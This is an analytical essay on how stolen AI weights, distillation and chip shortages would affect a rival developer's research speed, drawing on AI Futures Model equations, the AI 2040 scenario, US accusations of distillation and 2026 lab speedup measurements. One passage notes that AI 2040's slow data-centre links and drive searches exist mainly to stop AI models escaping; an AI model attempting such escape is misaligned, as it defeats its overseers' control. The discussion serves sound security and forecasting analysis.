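The research speeds in *AI 2027* are largely judgements about fictional AI models. In December 2025 its forecasters replaced the underlying calculations with the AI Futures Model, which works out research speed from a developer's coding labour, chips and skill at choosing experiments. Stolen weights affect these three inputs very differently.

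With median settings, the old calculations had AI fully automating coding in 2027 or 2028. With the new model, AI Futures moved that to 2032, in large part because they expected less help from AI before that point. This lower expectation also reduces the value of the theft in *AI 2027*. Agent-2 can't yet replace OpenBrain's programmers, so it would probably make research less than three times as fast, for its owner or for a thief. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that replaces a company's programmers had since moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028.

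### From coding to better software

The model first splits coding into many tasks. The share that AI can do rises with the AI's effective compute, which is the training compute a developer would need to match it with present-day methods. AI coders running on chips add to the human labour on those tasks. Doing the easy tasks faster makes up for little of the slowness on the hard ones, so the gains stay modest until AI can do nearly all of them.

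Coding labour L then combines with experiment compute C to give X, the rate at which a developer gets through experiments:

X = (α·C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α)·L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

The exponents, 0.65 for experiment compute and 0.5 for coding labour, represent diminishing returns. Increasing coding labour 100-fold raises its effective amount only 10-fold, because coders working in parallel duplicate effort. The same increase in experiment compute raises its effective amount about 20-fold. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour. Because ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other, so even unlimited coding labour speeds research up only to a ceiling. The forecasters are very unsure how high that ceiling is, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

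An experiment is worth more if somebody chose it well. The forecasters call this skill research taste, and they include setting research directions and learning from results. Taste T multiplies the value of every experiment, which gives total research effort R:

R = T × X

A median researcher at a leading company has a taste of 1, and the best in a thousand has a taste of 3.7 in the December version. An AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of its effective compute, and each standard deviation makes experiments about 1.5 times as valuable. A company's T is the average taste of the researchers who remain after AI has replaced everyone it outperforms. T rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and quickly once the whole company relies on AI's judgement.

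Research effort improves software efficiency S, which is how much a developer gets out of each unit of training compute:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R

The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. In the December version, effective compute is S multiplied by all the training compute used so far. More effective compute produces better coders and better taste, which in turn speed up improvements to S.

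Research taste matters most late in the process, when coding is automated and experiment compute is scarce. If taste improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without new chips. Under Lifland's December settings, the chance of this was 38 per cent. In other runs, the acceleration fades and the developer needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

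### Which inputs a thief gets

| Input | Where the follower gets it |
|---|---|
| Share of coding tasks that AI can do | Stolen weights |
| Coding done per chip | Stolen weights, if its chips run the model well |
| Number of AI coders | Its own chips |
| Experiment compute | Its own chips |
| Research taste | Stolen weights |
| Software efficiency | Its own research, and leaked secrets |

In the model, research taste doesn't depend on the number of copies. A project with a thousand AI researchers of excellent judgement gets as much from each experiment as one with a million equally good researchers. A follower with few chips therefore keeps the full gain in taste, though its chips still limit how many experiments it can run.

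The following example, which is not an AI Futures Project forecast, applies these equations to a thief. Suppose that AI does all the coding and that the leader's AI has the taste of the best human researchers, worth 4 on current estimates. The follower has half the leader's chips and divides them the same way. Its experiment compute then counts for 2^−0.65, or 64 per cent, of the leader's, and its coding labour for 2^−0.5, or 71 per cent. X lies between these two figures for any value of α, so the follower runs 64 to 71 per cent as many experiments as the leader.

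The table compares two followers. One has its own AI, which codes as well as the leader's but has only median taste. The other has stolen the leader's model. The leader's research effort is 4.

| Follower's share of the leader's chips | Experiments, relative to the leader | Research effort with its own AI | Research effort with the stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 64–71% | 0.6–0.7 | 2.5–2.8 |
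| A fifth | 35–45% | 0.35–0.45 | 1.4–1.8 |
| A tenth | 22–32% | 0.2–0.3 | 0.9–1.3 |

With half as many chips as the leader, the thief does four times as much research as before the theft, but only about two-thirds as much as the leader. With a tenth as many, it does roughly as much as the leader could with all its chips and median taste. This large gain for a small project comes entirely from wasting fewer experiments. To match the leader with half the chips through better taste alone, the follower would need taste 1.4 to 1.6 times as good as the leader's, or up to one standard deviation better.

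Applying the same percentages to OpenBrain's August multiplier of 25 gives 16 to 18 for a thief with an equally good model. DeepCent's multiplier that month is 10 in *AI 2027*, so under the newer equations, too, a good part of its shortfall seems to come from having an older model.

### Does taste travel with the weights?

A model probably learns research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, by seeing how experiments turn out. If so, its taste becomes less reliable as research moves into areas it has never seen, and the follower updates it more slowly because it runs fewer experiments. The equations omit this effect and treat taste as a general ability that works equally well on any new problem. They do tie taste to effective compute, so a follower that can't keep training its stolen copy still falls behind in taste.

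The scale is also uncertain beyond the human range. A survey of 12 people gave some support to the idea that each standard deviation multiplies the value of experiments by about the same amount. Under that rule, the experiments of an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would be about 50 times as valuable, but there are no human researchers at that level to check the rule against. A thief would get the same multiplier, whatever it is, so this uncertainty affects the absolute value of a theft more than the ratio between two rivals with the same model.

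Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a speculative estimate that each tenfold increase in effective compute might give three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals, such as a move from 1,000th best to 50th. If that is right, a follower with a third of the leader's chips could run as many copies of the stolen model as the leader ran of an earlier model with a tenth of the effective compute, and each copy would be much better at its job than the earlier ones.

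The model assumes that a discovery improves everyone's software by the same proportion, which is one of its weaker points when comparing developers with different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the biggest algorithmic advances, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, help only at large scale. There, they can have the same effect as using 10 to 50 times as much compute or more. A follower with half the leader's compute may have enough to benefit from most such advances, but one with a twentieth could gain much less from its discoveries even if it chose its experiments perfectly.

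The follower might respond by choosing research that needs fewer chips. Lifland thinks that developers with vast amounts of AI labour will shift towards such work, which makes his own forecast of the intelligence explosion slightly faster. A follower short of chips has the most reason to make this shift.

Superhuman taste may also arrive late. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, doesn't rely on superhuman taste or on the complete automation of coding. Most of its simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, at current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress. In that case, a thief still gets a great deal of automated labour but depends more on buying chips as fast as the leader does.

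### Improvements need training

The December version makes a simplification that overstates how quickly a follower could improve a stolen model. It multiplies current software efficiency by all the training compute ever spent, so a new discovery immediately improves models that finished training long ago. In this version, a follower with stolen weights that thinks of a better algorithm gets a better model almost at once, without using any compute to train it.

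In its summer 2026 revision, AI Futures Project made the model account for the training needed to put software improvements to use. Effective compute now grows only as the developer trains:

dE/dt = P × S

Here P is the rate at which the developer spends compute on training. A discovery makes only future training more productive. The change slowed the forecast intelligence explosion somewhat and made very fast ones less likely.

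Suppose the leader's model embodies 100 units of effective training and the leader adds 10 units a month. A discovery then doubles software efficiency. In the December version, the model jumps to 200 units at once, and so does a stolen copy once the thief learns of the discovery. In the revised version, the leader adds 20 units a month and reaches 200 after five months, while a thief with half the chips adds 10 units a month and takes ten months to reach 200.

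The thief is worse off if it has the weights without the latest methods. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a thief with half the leader's training compute and methods six months old adds only 29 per cent as much effective training each month. If they improve tenfold a year, it adds 16 per cent. In the model, though, the thief's next improvements are easier to find because it starts from a lower level.

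### How much longer the follower takes

One simulation with the revised equations closely resembles a thief's situation. It starts with the leading developer at a given milestone, holds its labour and compute fixed, and measures how long it needs to reach a later milestone. It then repeats the run with a tenth of the compute for experiments, AI researchers and training. The developer keeps its best model and everything it knows, so it is in the same position as a follower that has stolen both the weights and the secrets. With less compute, reaching the later milestone takes about six times as long in the median case, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

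Six is well above the 2.5 implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier guess, which allowed only for fewer experiments. If research effort varies with compute to the power e, the equations give a long-run slowdown, for compute cut by a factor of k, of

N = k^((e + β) / (1 + β))

The smaller project has to make up for missing training with better software, which is harder to improve further. It loses only the research effort if ideas hardly get harder to find (β near 0), but nearly the full factor k if they get much harder.

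A sixfold slowdown at k = 10 implies a whole exponent of 0.78. For a follower with half the leader's chips, N is then about 1.7 (range 1.5 to 1.9). Just after the theft, the follower's model improves at half the leader's rate because the follower trains half as much. The rate then rises towards 58 per cent of the leader's as the follower's software catches up with its needs.

Dean's multipliers for *AI 2027* are much more favorable to DeepCent. With these multipliers, DeepCent has taken eight months by December 2027 to do the research that OpenBrain did in about 6.4, a ratio of 1.25. At a ratio of 1.7, DeepCent would end the year 3.3 months behind instead of 1.6, even without counting American sabotage.

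The gap grows with the length of the intelligence explosion. When the AI Futures Model came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was 18 months, and Lifland's was two years. If a follower with half the chips stole the leader's model and know-how at the start of that period, it would reach superintelligence about 13 months after the leader under Kokotajlo's forecast and 17 months after under Lifland's. Across the full range for N, the gap under Kokotajlo's forecast is 8 to 16 months.

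Without the theft, the follower would first have to build that model itself. If it starts seven months behind, this takes seven months at the leader's past pace or 12 at its own slower pace. It would then have the same remaining work to do on the same chips, so it would finish 20 to 25 months after the leader instead of 13. On this model, then, a theft saves the follower little more than the time it would have needed to build the stolen model. A thief that stays close to the leader afterwards must be getting something else, such as a steady supply of secrets or another copy.

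These numbers are rough. The simulation holds both projects' compute constant, though the leader's would really be growing, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the intelligence explosion itself than on when it begins. The simulation also treats training as one continuous run. If a new network design forces developers to start from scratch, the follower loses the accumulated training it stole and has to replace it at half the speed.

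Growth in compute matters as much as the amount a developer already has. With Kokotajlo's settings in the December version of the model, stopping the growth of experiment and training compute at the start of 2027 delays automated coding from 2030 to 2039. A follower that can't buy more chips could therefore fall much further behind than one would expect from its share of compute on the day of the theft.

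The 2026 revision also made taste, the skill of choosing experiments, somewhat more important. After early results from a test of this skill in AI, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast it grows by about a tenth. He also now values the best researchers at 4 times the median, up from 3.7. Both changes favour whoever has the best model, including a rival that stole it.

### AI 2040 and the hidden project

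In July 2026 the same forecasters, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that recommends a way to avoid the race. In it, America and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a contributor, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments jointly take control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step.

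The plan makes stealing weights very hard. Connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, compared with three months for Agent-3 in *AI 2027*. Guards also search people for storage drives. These measures are mainly meant to stop AI models from escaping, but they would also stop a spy.

By contrast, developers in *AI 2040* have to publish their algorithmic research, so a hidden project gets nearly all the know-how without doing the research itself. The scenario relies on a lack of chips to hold the project back. The forecasters expect inspectors to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and estimate that a secret Chinese project with the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world had about 200 million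 at the start of 2029 and used half of them for AI research. A reader asked why the project would need over ten years to finish what everyone else could have done in about one. The forecasters replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it.

*AI 2040* also treats China as the follower. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason for China to sign, since an enforced tie is better than losing. AI Futures Project put China's actual lag at about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is close to the six months in *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project still thought 12 per cent was a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute. It doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached SL3, the security level it had predicted for OpenBrain by then, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents. The weights themselves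 might be better protected.

Several critics doubt that a chip shortage is enough protection. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader expected researchers to discover a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict the spread of such ideas. Another replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which fits Epoch AI's findings. If the first reader is right, a rival with few chips could win even without a stolen model.

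A different objection was that published techniques might make models already in circulation dangerously capable. The need for retraining partly addresses this, because anyone who holds such a model has to use compute to apply the new technique. But this gives little protection if the technique takes little training.

The plan also depends on slowing algorithmic progress. Dean, a proponent of the plan, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation, because the duty to publish would not discourage research enough. One critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithms by more than a factor of two and proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips instead. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as *Plan A* or better, but pointed out that 100,000 hidden chips would give a secret project more of an advantage in a world that had destroyed all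 its other chips.

Others attacked the plan's politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He reports that the forecasters themselves give the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and give the agreement a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness about how companies train AI but objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions once both sides can see each other's chips.

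## Distillation: a partial copy obtained without the weights

No theft of a leading AI model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed, a year after the December 2025 cut-off in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Known intruders have obtained other data or access to a model. In October 2026 hackers took billing records, login secrets and datasets from the AI infrastructure company Fireworks (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Earlier that year a group used Anthropic's Mythos without permission, which techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* describes as access to the model, not theft of it.

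This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A thief would want to keep using the model undisturbed, and a victim might not notice the theft or might want to keep it from its investors. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading companies' security at about SL3, which is too weak to stop the most capable states.

The closest real case to weight theft is distillation, in which a follower trains its own model on the answers of a leader's stronger model. The follower never has the leader's weights, but it gets part of the capability that the leader used its compute to build.

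### How distillation works

The developer asks a strong model, the teacher, many questions and collects the answers. The developer then throws out the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest one token at a time. After each wrong prediction, training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token slightly more likely. With enough examples, the student also improves on questions the teacher never answered, because it has learned general methods such as breaking a proof into steps.

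A developer that owns the teacher can also copy its probability for every possible next token, which carries much more information than the single token it output. A rival that buys the teacher's answers usually sees only the text.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers had GPT-4 write training material in languages other than Chinese, and a team that included the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on a program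 together. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to developers short of chips because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, according to Fox News. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and others in a February 2026 memo to Congress, which Mahmood described in testimony to a House committee.

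Sixteen million exchanges provide far less data than a model needs to train from scratch. If the average answer ran to between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, the three companies got 16 to 160 billion tokens, about 0.1 to 1 per cent of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. The follower still has to do its own pre-training. It uses the distilled answers late in training, when a small amount of good data can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

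### Distillation compared with theft

| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Model obtained | The leader's own, perhaps before its release | A weaker or narrower one, based on models already on sale |
| Compute needed | Enough to run a model of the leader's size | Enough to train the student, which can be small and cheap to run |
| How often it works | Perhaps once | With every new release |
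| How to stop it | Secure the weights beforehand | Find the customers doing it and block them |

The second row partly favours distillation. A student a fifth the size of its teacher performs worse, but the follower can run roughly five times as many copies on the same chips. A thief can also get this benefit by distilling the stolen model into a smaller one, with access to all of the model's output probabilities, no limit on questions and no account that anyone could block.

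It is less clear whether distillation passes on the skills that matter most for AI research. The material in these cases is mostly code, mathematics and language. The public answers from a leader's model contain few examples of choosing well between expensive experiments, so a student model may learn to code like its teacher without learning research taste.

A follower can also skip the training and use the leader's model directly. MiniMax did this when it used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code for its own software, according to the American agencies discussed below. For a company with few chips, this has one advantage over theft. The inference runs on the leader's chips, so the follower is limited only by its compute for experiments. But the leader can cut off access, and a rival would struggle to hide its use of the model at the scale that automated research requires. The AI workforce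 that Dean gives OpenBrain for early 2027, 300,000 copies producing 230 tokens a second each, would generate 160 billion tokens in about 39 minutes.

### The accusations against six companies

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hide who is using the models. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

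The advisory makes unusually specific allegations, including that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

Some of the details are questionable, though. The agencies say that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used the two American models for later versions, but not in the period the agencies give. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The main accusation may still be true, but these problems are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

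The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The figure is misleading, but probably because it leaves out experiments and unreleased models, which usually cost far more than the final training run, as Denain and Wu found. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for Claude's mid-sized models, even 160 billion tokens of distilled data would cost $2.4 million, and Anthropic's figure covers three companies. The cost of the distilled data looks enormous only if it includes what the American companies spent building the teacher models.

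The agencies write that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean the government directed it, and that the agencies call even awareness only likely. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

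### Why it is hard to stop

A company can restrict its weights to a small group, but it has to send its model's answers to customers. To stop distillation, it must therefore tell distillers from other customers. The three agencies recommend that companies watch for suspicious accounts and share what they learn about them. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

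The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. This seems right, and researchers and programmers who send thousands of automated requests would be the most likely to be affected.

In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) thinks direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that followers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. These conversations come from real customers asking real questions, so the leader has nothing suspicious to detect. Once a follower has openly released a distilled model, anyone can use it as a teacher model.

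### How much of the gap it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and said distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

When American officials raised distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official, they promised nothing concrete. Distillation is indeed legal and common everywhere, and Chinese government documents encourage it as a way to get cheap models into factories. OpenAI and Anthropic object specifically to the use of their models to build competitors, which their terms restrict.

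American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models. This suggests that the Chinese models contain something valuable, although using a model its owner has published is different from evading a ban.

Nobody has published a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without answers from American models, which would show how much those answers help. The number of answers used can't show this, because a few thousand well-chosen examples can help more than a billion bad tokens. The best evidence for the Chinese side is the early version of R1 that made its large gain in mathematics through trial and reward, without a teacher's worked solutions. But R1's base model may have learned from American answers before that stage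 began.

In a White House memo of April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said that distillation lets foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). If the match is partly superficial, distillation narrows the gap in test scores more than the gap in ability. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong warned that relying too much on their own method could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for somebody else's next breakthrough.

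### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that Chinese developers have the talent to compete but not the chips. According to the paper, they stay close to American developers by smuggling in restricted American chips or renting them abroad, and by distilling American models.

In the first scenario, America closes both routes. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match a major advance released that year until 2029 or 2030. In the second, America does nothing more or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

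Anthropic adds that tighter chip controls would also weaken distillation, because doing it well requires a minimum amount of compute. That fits the arithmetic above. Training on the distilled data takes little compute, but the follower needs a strong student model to start with.

The paper gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months. Suppose China was six months behind in mid-2026. Two years later, it would be 12 months behind if it had repeated the leader's progress at three-quarters of the leader's original speed, and 24 months behind if it had gone at a quarter of that speed. A 12-month gap is believable if the controls work, but a 24-month gap would require Chinese progress to slow drastically or American progress to speed up a great deal through AI research.

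Anthropic may be right about distillation, but it has a large commercial interest in this argument. It sells access to Claude, which competes with cheap Chinese models and is one of the models that Chinese companies distil. The policies it asks for, including a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal, would protect its business even if they protected no one else.

Opponents of chip controls argue that scarcity pushes Chinese companies to design their own chips and find more efficient algorithms. Anthropic replies that Huawei remains far behind Nvidia, and that finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments. The second reply is stronger because every model of research speed covered so far includes it in some form.

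Others worry more about American companies controlling who may use AI. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, describes a broadcaster in New Zealand building speech models for the Māori language and farmers in East Africa diagnosing crop disease on a phone without a signal. Mozilla argues that people like these could not have rented what they needed. Anthropic's paper treats the spread of cheap Chinese models mainly as a source of influence for Beijing and barely discusses the people who would go without them.

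The first scenario also increases the incentive for theft, because a government that is two years behind and losing ground has much more to gain from stealing a model than one that is four months behind and can distil. In *AI 2027*, China decides to steal a model because it is falling behind. Closing the other two routes without securing the weights would make theft more tempting.

### How far behind the followers are

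The best public evidence on the lag comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as well on the same index to when the open-weight model's weights were published. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. DeepSeek's R1 had been 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind.

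Others have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI averages it over time on an index of many benchmarks, and Mozilla compares the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

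| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out (Raschka) | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking ability (Barry) | 6–7 months |
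| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The shortest lag figures are measured on the day the follower releases a model, when its lag is smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, which is how Kimi's went from 64 days to 93. If Moonshot released a new model every three months and was 64 days behind each time, its average lag would be about 109 days, close to Epoch AI's figure of four months.

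The difference between public and private test scores is harder to dismiss. Followers do worse on tests whose questions they can't have seen, so public scores probably overstate their ability. Distillation might contribute to this, because a developer tends to collect answers to the kinds of questions its model will be judged on. Training on public tests would have the same effect, even without distillation.

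The sources also disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag at three months, so by its measure the gap has widened a little. By Mozilla's measure, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Trends like these rarely last that long, and a follower that learns from the leader's released models should find the last part of the gap the hardest to close.

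Amazon's position in the table suggests that chips don't explain everything. Amazon has far more of them than Moonshot, yet its open model is about three months further behind. Amazon may have put less effort into the model, or it may have kept to terms of use that Moonshot ignored.

### Reading the lag as evidence about theft

These figures reflect a world in which followers distil models, smuggle chips and pick up leaked methods but, as far as anyone knows, have not stolen the best weights, so they are a useful starting point for judging the effect of a theft. A Chinese developer that stole the best model on public sale would gain about three to seven months in the quality of the model it could run. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. The current lead is only months, though it would be years in Anthropic's first scenario.

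The jump would be bigger if the stolen model were unreleased. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, a thief gains three months more than a comparison of public models would show. Chinese developers can hold models back too, and Anthropic thinks they increasingly do, so the true lag could be longer or shorter than the lag between public models.

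A short lag doesn't rule out a secret theft either. A government that had stolen a model would be foolish to release it, and could use it for research while its companies' public models stayed months behind.

The lag doesn't measure how fast a thief would do research with stolen weights. A benchmark score measures one copy of a model, and a follower can match it without having the chips to run 300,000 copies or test their ideas. A follower whose score comes partly from distillation may also be further behind in its own methods than the score suggests. If the leaders cut off its access to their models' answers, the lag would grow, and the increase would be better evidence of its independent research than today's figures are.

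Leading companies may cut off that supply without meaning to, because distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, so DeepCent has no answers to learn from and China has to steal the weights. If real companies start withholding their best research models too, followers could keep matching the best public models while falling further behind the withheld ones.

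## Research speedups measured inside AI companies in 2026

The forecasts assume that a better model makes research much faster for whoever runs it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published figures on how much AI was helping their own research. All three have strong models and plenty of chips, so a thief with fewer chips would be unlikely to benefit as much.

### What the companies reported

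OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much its researchers use coding agents, how they spend their time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents completed 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of jobs writing the code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

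Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models as raters, so the estimate would be too high if those models tend to overrate Claude's contribution.

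Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speedup, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

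By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He said this in an interview that The News International reported at the end of November. An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, but newer models may have sped up research since October. If the October report was right, a developer can have an excellent model, a huge stock of chips and mostly AI-written code without its research getting noticeably faster. That would count against forecasts that a thief's research would speed up within weeks.

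### Why these figures are not multipliers

The AI R&D progress multiplier compares how fast algorithms improve with and without AI. OpenAI's 46 per cent is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably because they expected the agent to succeed. It leaves out the tasks they kept for themselves and the time they spent checking results.

A generous calculation shows how far the figure is from a multiplier. Suppose the 46 per cent applied to all research work, and each success saved the researcher all the time the task would have taken. The same staff could then do 1 / (1 − 0.46), or 1.85, times as much work. But they would still need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

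labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With the same chips, 1.85 times the labour makes research only 1.4 times faster. The same calculation with Anthropic's 26 per cent makes research about 1.2 times faster.

The true speedup could be lower still, because people also use AI for work they would otherwise not have done. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure for this reason. If agents write ten analyses that nobody would previously have thought worth writing, AI's share of the work rises a lot but research hardly speeds up.

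Counting code has a similar problem. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much faster its researchers were working. Readers discussed a case in which coding took half of a researcher's time and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding could only double useful output, because the other work would then fill all of the researcher's time. A much larger increase in code would suggest that much of the extra code was of little use.

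Google DeepMind's index measures results, but it can't separate the help of AI from the effect of more chips. As a measure of research speed, pretraining loss, which is how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, has the same problem. It also misses everything a developer gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI published its loss trend in November, and Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan discusses loss as a way for companies to set limits on how fast they advance.

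### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring a speedup. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

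Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

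These figures describe overall progress, including the part that comes from growing compute. Suppose, as *AI 2027* does, that algorithms normally account for half of progress, and that AI speeds up only that half. The multiplier is then

m = 1 + 2s(g − 1)

where g is how many times faster overall progress has become and s is the share of the increase that AI caused.

| Overall progress compared with before | AI's share of the increase | AI R&D progress multiplier |
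|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times as fast | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1.9 times as fast | 50% | 1.9 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 80% | 1.6 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 50% | 1.4 |

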